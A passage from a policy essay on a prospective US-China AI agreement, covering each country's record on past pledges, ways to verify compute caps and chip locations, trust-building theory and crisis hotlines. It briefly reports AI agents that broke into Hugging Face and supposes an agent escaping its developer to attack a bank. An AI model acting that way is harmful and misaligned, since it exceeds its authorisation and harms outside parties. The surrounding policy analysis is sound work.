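Sun told his audience that China "always delivers on its promises". The record is more mixed.

The closest precedent for an AI agreement is the cyber pledge of September 25, 2015. Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal business secrets for its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Washington had charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies in 2014, and it had been preparing sanctions in the weeks before the pledge.

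For a while, the hacking declined. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), it counted more than 60 network intrusions a month in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, so the pledge cannot fully explain it. FireEye also pointed to American pressure and Xi's reorganization of the armed forces, and noted that the remaining groups may have become harder to detect.

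The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with stealing from technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to protect. The pledge also had no procedure for judging violations. The distillation dispute has the same problem, because the two governments have no agreed way to decide whether distillation counts as theft by hacking.

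Since joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, China has a better record of following specific rulings than of keeping its general promises. In 2014 it lost a case over limits on its rare earth exports, and it removed the quotas and export taxes within about a year. In 2025 it restricted rare earths again, this time through licenses that it justified on security grounds. China has sometimes been very slow to comply with rulings. The WTO ruled in 2012 that China discriminated against foreign card-payment companies, but American Express did not get a license to process domestic payments until 2020. China also promised when it joined to report regularly on its local governments' subsidies, but it gave the WTO no such report until 2016.

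In early 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that Washington had been wrong to support China's entry on such weak terms. That year the trade lawyers James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, which favors free trade, found that China had usually opened its market at least somewhat after losing a case. Both judgments can be right, because a ruling on a particular quota specifies exactly what Beijing must change, whereas a promise to become more of a market economy leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

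The best-documented case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which bans chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China joined in 1991 and reported that it had ended production of one of them, CFC-11, before its 2010 deadline. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration found that world emissions of CFC-11 had been about 25% higher since 2012 than in the decade before. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a nonprofit, then found Chinese factories using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

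Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped locate the source. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol calculated that eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That explained at least 40–60% of the global increase. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers. Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in 2021 that the region's emissions had returned to their level before the increase by 2019.

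Nobody has shown that the central government approved the illegal production. The episode suggests that Beijing can fail to control its own companies for years but can correct the failure once foreigners produce good evidence, and both lessons apply to AI developers.

### America's record

The United States has more often left agreements than secretly cheated on them. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defenses since 1972. He wanted defenses against smaller states such as North Korea, and did not accuse Russia of cheating. The treaty allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if its "supreme interests" were at risk, so the exit was legal. The day after the exit took effect in June 2002, Russia abandoned another arms treaty, START II.

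The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, which China helped negotiate, is a more worrying precedent for Beijing. Iran limited its nuclear program, and other countries lifted sanctions in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored its sanctions because he thought the deal was too weak and too short. About a year later, Iran began to exceed the limits. Good verification had shown that Iran was complying, but it could not keep the United States in the deal.

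In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that a future president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty.

American policy on the Paris climate agreement has changed with each new president since 2017. The United States and China formally joined on the same day in September 2016, under Obama and Xi. Trump withdrew the United States in November 2020, Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026. China stayed in, and its leaders could reasonably feel that they had made a joint commitment with a partner that then left twice.

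AI policy has been at least as changeable. The 2024 AI talks lapsed after Trump took office. In May 2025, his administration canceled Biden's worldwide system of chip export limits two days before companies had to comply. It also agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 again three months after banning them. According to Fudan's commentary on Amodei, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign access to two models, and the company had to disable them for everyone. Wang can cite these reversals when he asks for "policy continuity and stability".

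The United States has also broken rules that still bound it. In 2020 a WTO panel found that Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods violated the organization's rules. The United States appealed to a body that could no longer hear cases because Washington had blocked the appointment of its judges. China can fairly point to this case when American officials bring up China's WTO record.

### Why some agreements lasted

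These cases support only modest conclusions because they are prominent ones, and failures attract more attention than compliance. The clearest conclusion is that promises lasted longer when outsiders could detect a breach without the accused government's permission. Scientists in South Korea could detect Chinese CFC-11 in the air. Exporters knew at once whether China had lifted a quota. Victims of commercial hacking often did not know what hackers had taken, and proving that a government had ordered the theft meant revealing intelligence.

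How much a government had to give up to keep a promise also mattered. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries helped pay to convert Chinese factories, and companies had substitutes to sell. Beijing gave up nothing important when it closed the illegal producers. But stolen technology served its industrial plans, and Beijing had less reason to hold back once the trade war had begun. The Bush administration likewise valued missile defense more than a treaty with a weakened Russia.

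Senate approval has protected agreements less than one might expect. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and a president withdrew from it 30 years later. The United States has stayed in the Montreal Protocol, which the Senate also approved, but that agreement kept the support of both parties and much of the chemical industry. The Iran deal and the Paris Agreement never had support from both parties, which made them easy for a new president to abandon.

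The two records therefore call for different safeguards. Washington should worry most about hidden violations by Chinese companies or security services, which better detection could reduce. The main risk for Beijing should be a US reversal, whether by the next administration or by the same one a few months later. Inspectors cannot prevent that, but China would have more protection if each side delivered its benefits gradually, so that neither had given up much if the other withdrew.

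A duty to report AI incidents would require little of either government, although outsiders might not notice if an incident went unreported. Given this record, a cap on training would be much harder to sustain, because a developer could hide a violation inside a data center and either government might come to value the forbidden capability more than the agreement.

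## How could each side check the other's compliance?

How well one government can check the other's compliance depends on what the other has promised. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because these were hard to detect. An AI agreement would involve similar choices about what to cover. A satellite can spot a large data center but can't show what its chips are computing, and no instrument can detect that a researcher has thought of a better algorithm.

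*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) argues that whether governments sign an agreement at all can depend on how well they can check compliance. Most of the research concerns limits on training large models. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that a country's chips are doing the work it declares and that it has no undeclared data centers. The paper proposes six largely independent methods: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology. A determined government could probably get around the first three until engineers have done much more work on them.

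### Finding data centers

Researchers often measure a data center's size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Ten thousand H100s fit in a small building, but they draw about 10 megawatts and need heavy cooling equipment that is unusual on a building that size. The table uses figures from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| Size in H100s | Power | What a satellite sees | Can outsiders find it? |
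|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers on a small building | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Rarely |

In one test of satellite detection, a classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But detection would be harder if a government tried to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

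Electricity records can narrow the search for data centers, which draw a steady load day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so someone would still have to visit the site. The records also come from utilities, which in China are mostly state-owned. Satellite imagery is the least intrusive method available today, because it can be collected without anyone's permission and reveals no code or data.

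### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because secret data centers are hard to find. A registry would give every advanced chip an ID and track it from the factory until its destruction. This is feasible for new chips because their production depends on so few companies. TSMC in Taiwan dominates advanced packaging, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) thinks a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

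Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, but far more chips than a secret project would need. A registry would also have to cover the chips China makes, so Beijing would have to admit monitors to its factories. Each government would learn from the registry how much compute the other has and where, which both might consider a military secret.

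Chips could also help confirm their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could show that a chip had left its declared site while revealing almost nothing about what it was computing. However, the chip's owner would have to let it reply.

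Physical inspections need no new technology. Inspectors can recognize a data center as soon as they walk in and check its chips against the registry. However, they may also see equipment and working methods that the owner wants to keep secret, and they can't tell from occasional visits what the chips do the rest of the time.

### Checking what the chips compute

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can use this kind of data, along with power and network measurements, to identify AI training with about 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to disguise it. Ansari found no systematic test of such software against deliberate disguise. He also points out that European, American and British rules have all relied on companies to report their own compute honestly.

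A stronger check would use a record of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and notes which data it used between them. An inspector then picks a stretch of the training, repeats it and compares the results. If the samples match and the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' capacity, little is left for a secret training run. But researchers haven't yet shown that a developer couldn't fake a convincing record. The inspector would also need access to the model and its data, which rivals in the other country would want. One proposed solution is to repeat the work on a separate computer cluster that both governments secure and that reports only whether the results match. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools can check compliance without exposing such secrets.

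Each side would still worry about who built the checking equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both governments vet the devices that tap a cluster's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without any processor that both sides have to trust. The record would provide raw evidence of how a country used its compute, but inspectors would need other tools to interpret it. One advantage of external devices is that engineers could attach some of them to chips already in use.

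Devices built into the chips could reveal the most. They might count operations, keep a sealed log or disable the chip unless a regulator renewed its license. The H100 already has counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

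He argues that such chips don't need to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence. A government laboratory could pry open and alter a few chips, but hardly thousands. A back door added at the factory is a more serious threat, because it would affect every chip in a production run. Chinese officials already feared tampering with the H200, so they would be wary of a monitoring device in an American chip. An off switch would be even harder to accept, since whoever controlled it could shut down part of the other country's economy.

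### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Counting chips is a poor way to enforce a limit on research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of them. No known method reliably finds clusters that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, but they may already have learned a good deal by then.

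People may be easier to monitor. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them, pay for information about secret projects and protect those who provide it. A US program that gives financial whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets international inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit.

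These methods exist now, but it is hard to know how well they would work against a government. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. An engineer who exposed a secret state project in either country could face prison. Offering asylum might help, but the engineer's government would probably see it as recruiting spies. Having officials from a researcher's own country sit in on interviews could prevent mistreatment but would also discourage honest answers.

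Each government can use its intelligence agencies to check compliance without the other's consent. Intercepted messages, informants and unusual purchases could reveal a hidden project, though they could also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Intelligence is often hard to use in a dispute, because an accuser may not convince anyone without publishing the evidence, and may lose the source by publishing it. Cold War arms treaties partly dealt with this by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar monitoring. An AI agreement could include the same rule.

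### A detailed draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combines nearly all of these methods. They call the total number of operations used to train a model its training compute, and set different rules at different levels:

- Above 10^24 operations, the draft bans new training runs.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and approve a run in writing. They can examine the code and data, and the developer may use only approved methods.
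- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.
- For models that already exist, the draft bans further training above 10^23 operations.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. This limit matches the training thresholds, since 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years for 10^24. Monitors would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest clusters could take two years. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

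The draft also restricts research on better training methods, on training across scattered sites and on faster AI chips. A joint technical body would decide which work to ban and which to allow under supervision. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb a project trying to build superintelligence.

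Scher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. They see no political will for the agreement today. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and they call their research ban controversial. A few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. Military and intelligence agencies might refuse to open their data centers. The draft therefore offers lighter inspections for sensitive sites, but these could look unfair to other members. A government could also misuse the monitoring to control its own citizens.

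Another weakness is that either country could block a short-notice inspection of its own territory. The inspected country must grant access within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's executive council has approved the inspection by consensus, and at first the council's only members would be the United States and China. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected country no right to refuse such an inspection, though no member has ever requested one.

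One of the draft's assumptions is also out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously good enough to do much of the research leading to superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. AI now does a growing share of that research, so inspectors would also need to know what companies ask their finished models to do. This is harder to monitor than training and would reveal far more about a company's business.

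### Why a fixed limit on compute stops working

The most serious difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Suppose two governments cap training at 10^26 operations because they consider any model beyond that level too dangerous. After a year, a developer could build an equally capable model with about a sixth as many operations. To keep the same limit on capability, the governments would have to lower the cap to about 1.7 × 10^25, then divide it by six again the following year.

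The last column of the table shows how many H100s a developer would need to reach each cap in about four months, at the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume.

| Time since agreement | Cap that holds capability constant | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 |

At the start, a side that wanted to cheat would need a data center that satellites can usually find. Two years later, it could use a cluster small enough to pass for the equipment of an ordinary office building.

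The number of chips a cheat needs could fall more slowly. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold annual progress, and at that rate a cheat would still need about 1,100 chips after two years. Some of the most important improvements also work differently at small and large scales, so a developer with a few hundred chips might not get their full benefit. But progress could also come in jumps, as it did when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

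Experts also disagree about how high the cap should be. Koopmanschap and Barten compared proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues considered near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. The lowest cap would therefore ban another training run of that size, while the highest would allow runs more than 300 times as large.

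Governments could lower the cap on a fixed schedule, but they would be guessing how fast algorithms will improve, and companies would object each time. The draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which both governments have to agree. The draft's research restrictions are meant to slow the improvement itself, but inspectors would find them the hardest part to check.

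Limits on what a model can do, which Scher and colleagues would prefer, would avoid the problem in principle, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing the model after training may be too late if the developer has already lost control of it or a spy has stolen it. Compute thresholds also miss some gains, because a developer can improve a finished model with further training or let it work longer on each problem. A sensible compromise would use compute to decide which projects to inspect and base restrictions on tests during and after training.

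### How nuclear inspection compares

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the material they find, and they rely on seals, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images between visits. Scher and colleagues report that the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods for use in AI.

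Nuclear monitoring is an encouraging precedent for tracking chips. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are expensive, countable and hard to make without specialized equipment. The IAEA has also shown that inspectors can monitor a sensitive industry for decades without shutting it down. But uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so instruments can detect them at a border, while a crate of chips looks like other electronics. A thief can also copy a trained model, which is impossible with plutonium. And the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls sixfold every year, while the amount of material needed for a bomb does not shrink at that rate.

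The IAEA mainly checks countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so American and Soviet inspections of each other's arsenals are a closer precedent for Washington and Beijing. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. They weighed large vehicles and sometimes x-rayed them, but could not search the factories. The 1991 START treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years, and each side shared almost all the flight data from its missile tests.

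These rivals inspected each other despite deep distrust, so distrust alone does not make inspection impossible. But missiles are large, and inspectors can count them from outside. Monitors at the gate of a data center could measure its power, heat and network traffic, but would need to see much more to know what it was training. China was also not a party to these treaties, so Chinese and American officials have no comparable inspection routine to build on.

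### Which promises could each side check?

The table applies this evidence to promises that the two governments have made or might consider.

| Promise | Could the other side check it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Report AI incidents that harm outsiders | Partly, now | Victims may not know who attacked them |
| Test open-weight models before release | Partly, now | Outsiders can repeat the tests but cannot see when the developer ran them |
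| Declare data centers above 10,000 H100s | Mostly, now, with inspections | Deliberate concealment |
| Keep training below a compute cap | With inspectors always on site, or in several years with better devices | Small clusters and better algorithms |
| Stop certain kinds of AI research | Only in part | Many experiments need very few chips |
| Keep humans in control of weapons | Probably not reliably | The control is in software and procedures |

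A duty to report incidents is easier to check when an incident harms someone outside the laboratory that caused it. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and a foreign victim could have told its own government. An accident that stayed inside a laboratory would be much harder to discover, unless an employee reported it or an evaluator was working there.

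Checks on model testing would be uneven at first. American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it themselves, as they did with DeepSeek's, but the leading American models aren't available to download, and American companies may refuse Chinese officials even ordinary access. So Beijing would have good reason to ask for supervised testing of American models in return. Neither government could check models that the other's companies never release, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

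The presidents' understanding about military AI would be the hardest of these promises to verify. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that chooses its own targets, and a software update could turn the first into the second after inspectors left. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for checks by several countries instead of self-verification, and suggests limits on compute as one way to enforce them. But a compute limit would not show whether a person had approved an attack, and some military systems need little compute.

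The two armed forces could exchange written procedures, watch each other's exercises and keep records of who approved each use of force. After an accident, investigators could compare the records with what happened. These measures would make carelessness easier to notice, but a government could still secretly remove the human from the decision and restore the old procedure before an inspection.

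## Must trust come before an agreement?

A government that can't check a promise has to rely on what people usually call trust, which can mean different beliefs. Washington could believe that Beijing means it no harm. It could think Beijing hostile but expect it to keep a particular promise because breaking it would not be in Beijing's interest. Or it could doubt both Beijing's intentions and its promise, and still sign because it is confident of catching any cheating in time to respond.

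Past agreements between rivals mostly did not depend on goodwill. The 1963 test ban and the 1987 missile treaty relied on detecting violations, while the 2015 cyber pledge, whose breaches were hard to prove, did not last. A shared interest and a fair chance of detecting violations therefore seem to matter more than goodwill between the two governments.

Goodwill matters more when the evidence is ambiguous. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, the server logs might fit either an accident or an attack, and Beijing would probably judge which it was based on its opinion of Washington.

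### Osgood's small concessions

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that one side could begin to build trust by acting alone. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) describes Osgood's strategy, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). One side announces a more peaceful policy and takes a step large enough for its rival to notice but small enough to be safe. It invites the rival to choose a step in return, because a tense rival would probably consider any specific demand excessive.

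If the rival reciprocates, the first side can take a larger step. If it doesn't, the first side keeps taking small steps for a while to make the change harder to dismiss. It responds firmly to aggression but leaves room to resume cooperation. Harvard's Belfer Center adds that each step should be reversible, so that a failed attempt does little harm.

On June 10, 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons until there was a treaty. The Soviet Union paused its own tests without saying so and printed his speech in its main newspapers. The two governments completed the test ban in about six weeks. Each then announced cuts in its production of nuclear material for weapons, though neither verified the other's cuts. But Kennedy spoke only months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, so it is hard to know how much his gesture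 achieved by itself.

AI policy has one partial example. Bunn's list of Biden's small first steps includes a commitment that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. China endorsed the same principle in Lima in 2024. However, neither government had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine, so their commitments are little evidence of how either would behave when restraint meant giving up something it wanted.

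### Kydd's costly signals

A government that planned to cheat later could make a small concession now to lull its rival. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A concession then builds trust if it is risky enough that an untrustworthy state would refuse to make it.

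In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain a later version of his model. Suppose an agreement is worth 2 to a trustworthy state if both sides keep it, 1 if only that state cheats, 0 if both cheat and −1 if only the other cheats. An untrustworthy state instead gets 1 if both sides keep the agreement and 2 if it alone cheats, so it prefers cheating alone to mutual restraint.

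Before this main agreement, the two states take a first step with the same payoffs multiplied by *a*. A trustworthy state keeps the main agreement only if the other state cooperated on the first step. Let *t* be the chance that the other state is trustworthy.

- An untrustworthy state loses a by behaving well in the first step, whatever the other does. In return it gets a chance to cheat a trusting partner later, which is worth 2t on average. It will therefore reveal itself immediately if a is greater than 2t.
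- A trustworthy state gains a by cooperating with a trustworthy partner and loses a by cooperating with an untrustworthy one. When t is below one half, its average loss is a(1 − 2t), and the main agreement offers it 2t in return. It will take the risk if a is less than 2t/(1 − 2t).

The table shows how large the first step can be, relative to the main agreement.

| Chance that the other state is trustworthy | An untrustworthy state refuses above | A trustworthy state refuses above |
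|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |

Very distrustful states need a fairly small first step, and they have to judge its size almost exactly. But Kydd concluded that states seeking only security can always find a suitable step, however little they trust each other at first.

Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, mostly students, who played the game for small sums of money. Costlier first steps did reveal more about who was trustworthy. Trustworthy players accounted for fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first step was a fifth the size of the main one, and nearly 85% when it was twice the size.

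But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the main round 60–80% of the time, even after medium-sized first steps. Unlike governments, the players couldn't talk to each other, so we can't infer much about Washington and Beijing from the exact rates. But the results suggest that Kydd was too optimistic about pairs that start with little trust.

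Surveys of Americans are consistent with this. *Quick on the Draw* found that people saw mobilizing a small part of an army as hostile, but did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory. *Price of Peace* (2020), which studied the Iran nuclear deal, found that costly signals mostly persuaded those who needed the least reassurance. A Chinese concession on AI might therefore encourage Americans who already favor an agreement without persuading its opponents.

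### An AI example

Suppose Washington made American companies pause all new large training runs for three months. Following Osgood, the president would announce the pause and its purpose in advance, and invite China to take a step of its choice. Beijing might make a Chinese company delay publishing a powerful model's weights until outsiders had tested the model, a delay everyone could see. Washington could then extend the pause. If Chinese companies used the time to catch up instead, the pause would end on schedule.

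Kydd's question is whether a US government determined to dominate China would also pause. It would readily pause for a week, so a one-week pause would not show that the US wanted restraint. It would probably refuse to pause for three months, because that would use up much of a lead of three to seven months. A three-month pause would therefore be a credible signal. But losing that much of the lead could also deter a government that sincerely wanted restraint, and Trump has shown no interest in a pause or anything like it.

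Beijing would also need proof that the companies had stopped training, which satellites can't provide, so even a sincere pause might earn little trust.

Domestic rules may be a safer way to start. Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policies can reveal a state's international intentions without letting a rival exploit that state, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*. If China required companies to test unreleased models for loss of control, China would be safer whatever Washington did. Washington would also learn that Beijing took the danger seriously enough to burden its own companies. The signal would be imperfect, since a government can fear accidents and still want to win the AI race.

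### What the Moscow hotline achieved

Washington and Moscow were already negotiating their hotline before Kennedy's speech, so the speech did not produce it, although they reached agreement ten days later. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the proposal to 1958 and the formal negotiations to 1962. The two governments chose a written link because a telephone call could lead to mistranslations, outbursts and hasty decisions. The agreement required very little trust, since neither side had to give up a weapon or believe what the other wrote.

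The 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors was the first crisis in which both the American and Soviet leaders used the hotline. Neither used it in the three weeks before the war, as fighting became more likely. Once fighting began, Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days.

The hotline worked best on June 8, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. American aircraft flew towards the ship, and Moscow could have mistaken them for an intervention in the war. Johnson used it to explain what had happened, and Kosygin passed the information to Egypt. An AI incident could call for a similar message if a government needed to explain something that looked like an attack.

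Two days later, Kosygin used the same hotline to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. Johnson replied without making a threat, and the fighting soon ended. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline was a poor channel for negotiation, partly because messages arrived before the information that leaders needed to judge them. Moscow had told a KGB officer to find out how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened, but he met his American contact too late to affect the decision.

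### How two navies learned to work together

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required more of each side because it changed how American and Soviet crews behaved. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft had often harassed each other at close range. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes at an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

American and Soviet naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* (Smith). It required ships to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks, and it required the two navies to meet every year to review complaints. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973,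 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

Before the first review in 1973, Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel, the head of the American delegation, told his team to be completely honest and to take no interest in Soviet secrets. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), when his Soviet counterpart's luggage went missing, Weinel joked to him that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. The Soviet admiral told everyone what an honest man Weinel was.

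A better test came in September 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese efforts to recover the wreckage. Washington protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped. The annual reviews led both sides to make changes. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022), Navy Secretary John Lehman said that year that the Americans had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. The American and Russian navies were still holding these reviews in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

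The American and Soviet navies signed their agreement before they trusted each other. Neither wanted a collision, and crews could see most violations for themselves. The Soviet navy also liked the status it gained from dealing directly with the American navy, much as Beijing values recognition as an equal in AI. The officers came to trust each other later, as complaints led to changes at sea.

### Why US-China lines go unanswered

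The United States and China set up similar arrangements in 1998. In January, they signed an agreement on military safety at sea that borrowed many provisions from the 1972 text, including yearly consultations, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A hotline between their leaders opened that June, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.

The phone line between the two countries' leaders soon failed because one of them would not answer. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Chinese leader Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days, according to War on the Rocks.

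On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days after their emergency landing. War on the Rocks reports that China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to respond. An expert in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* said that President George W. Bush tried and failed 12 times to reach Jiang. The maritime agreement gave officers a forum to discuss the collision, but they met only months later, in Guam and Beijing.

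In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a crisis line, but Wei declined to talk. China's defense ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere", according to Fortune (2023). Military contacts resumed after Biden and Xi met that November.

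Beijing often uses silence as a protest. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes a history of Chinese officials suspending crisis channels, as they did during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. American officials may expect a quick answer to a hotline call because Moscow usually gave one, but Beijing sees no obligation to do the same. Chinese officials may also be afraid to answer until senior leaders have settled on an account of events.

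The two countries also have different goals. Washington wants to fly and sail near China's coast without accidents, while Beijing wants American forces to stay away. Some Chinese strategists suspect that a crisis line makes American patrols safer and therefore more frequent. Pedrozo thought the two countries' legal differences were one reason not to copy the Soviet agreement. He also pointed out that Chinese civilian vessels did much of the harassing, and a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover them. AI has a similar complication, because companies run most of the systems that could cause an incident.

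*A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023) argues that US-China crisis lines need a foundation of trust. The naval agreement suggests that a shared wish to avoid the same accident can be enough to start. An attack by an AI agent that escaped its developer would be fairly close to such an accident, since neither government would have ordered it. But if Beijing thought an American agency had sent the agent, it would probably be as slow to answer as it was in 2001.

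### Do expert talks change policy?

Unofficial experts can keep talking when governments won't. Brookings and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, led at first by the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. The two groups discussed limits on military AI and worked on a glossary, because matching English and Chinese terms don't always mean the same thing. Officials could use such a glossary, but the September 2026 agreement still left "incident" undefined.

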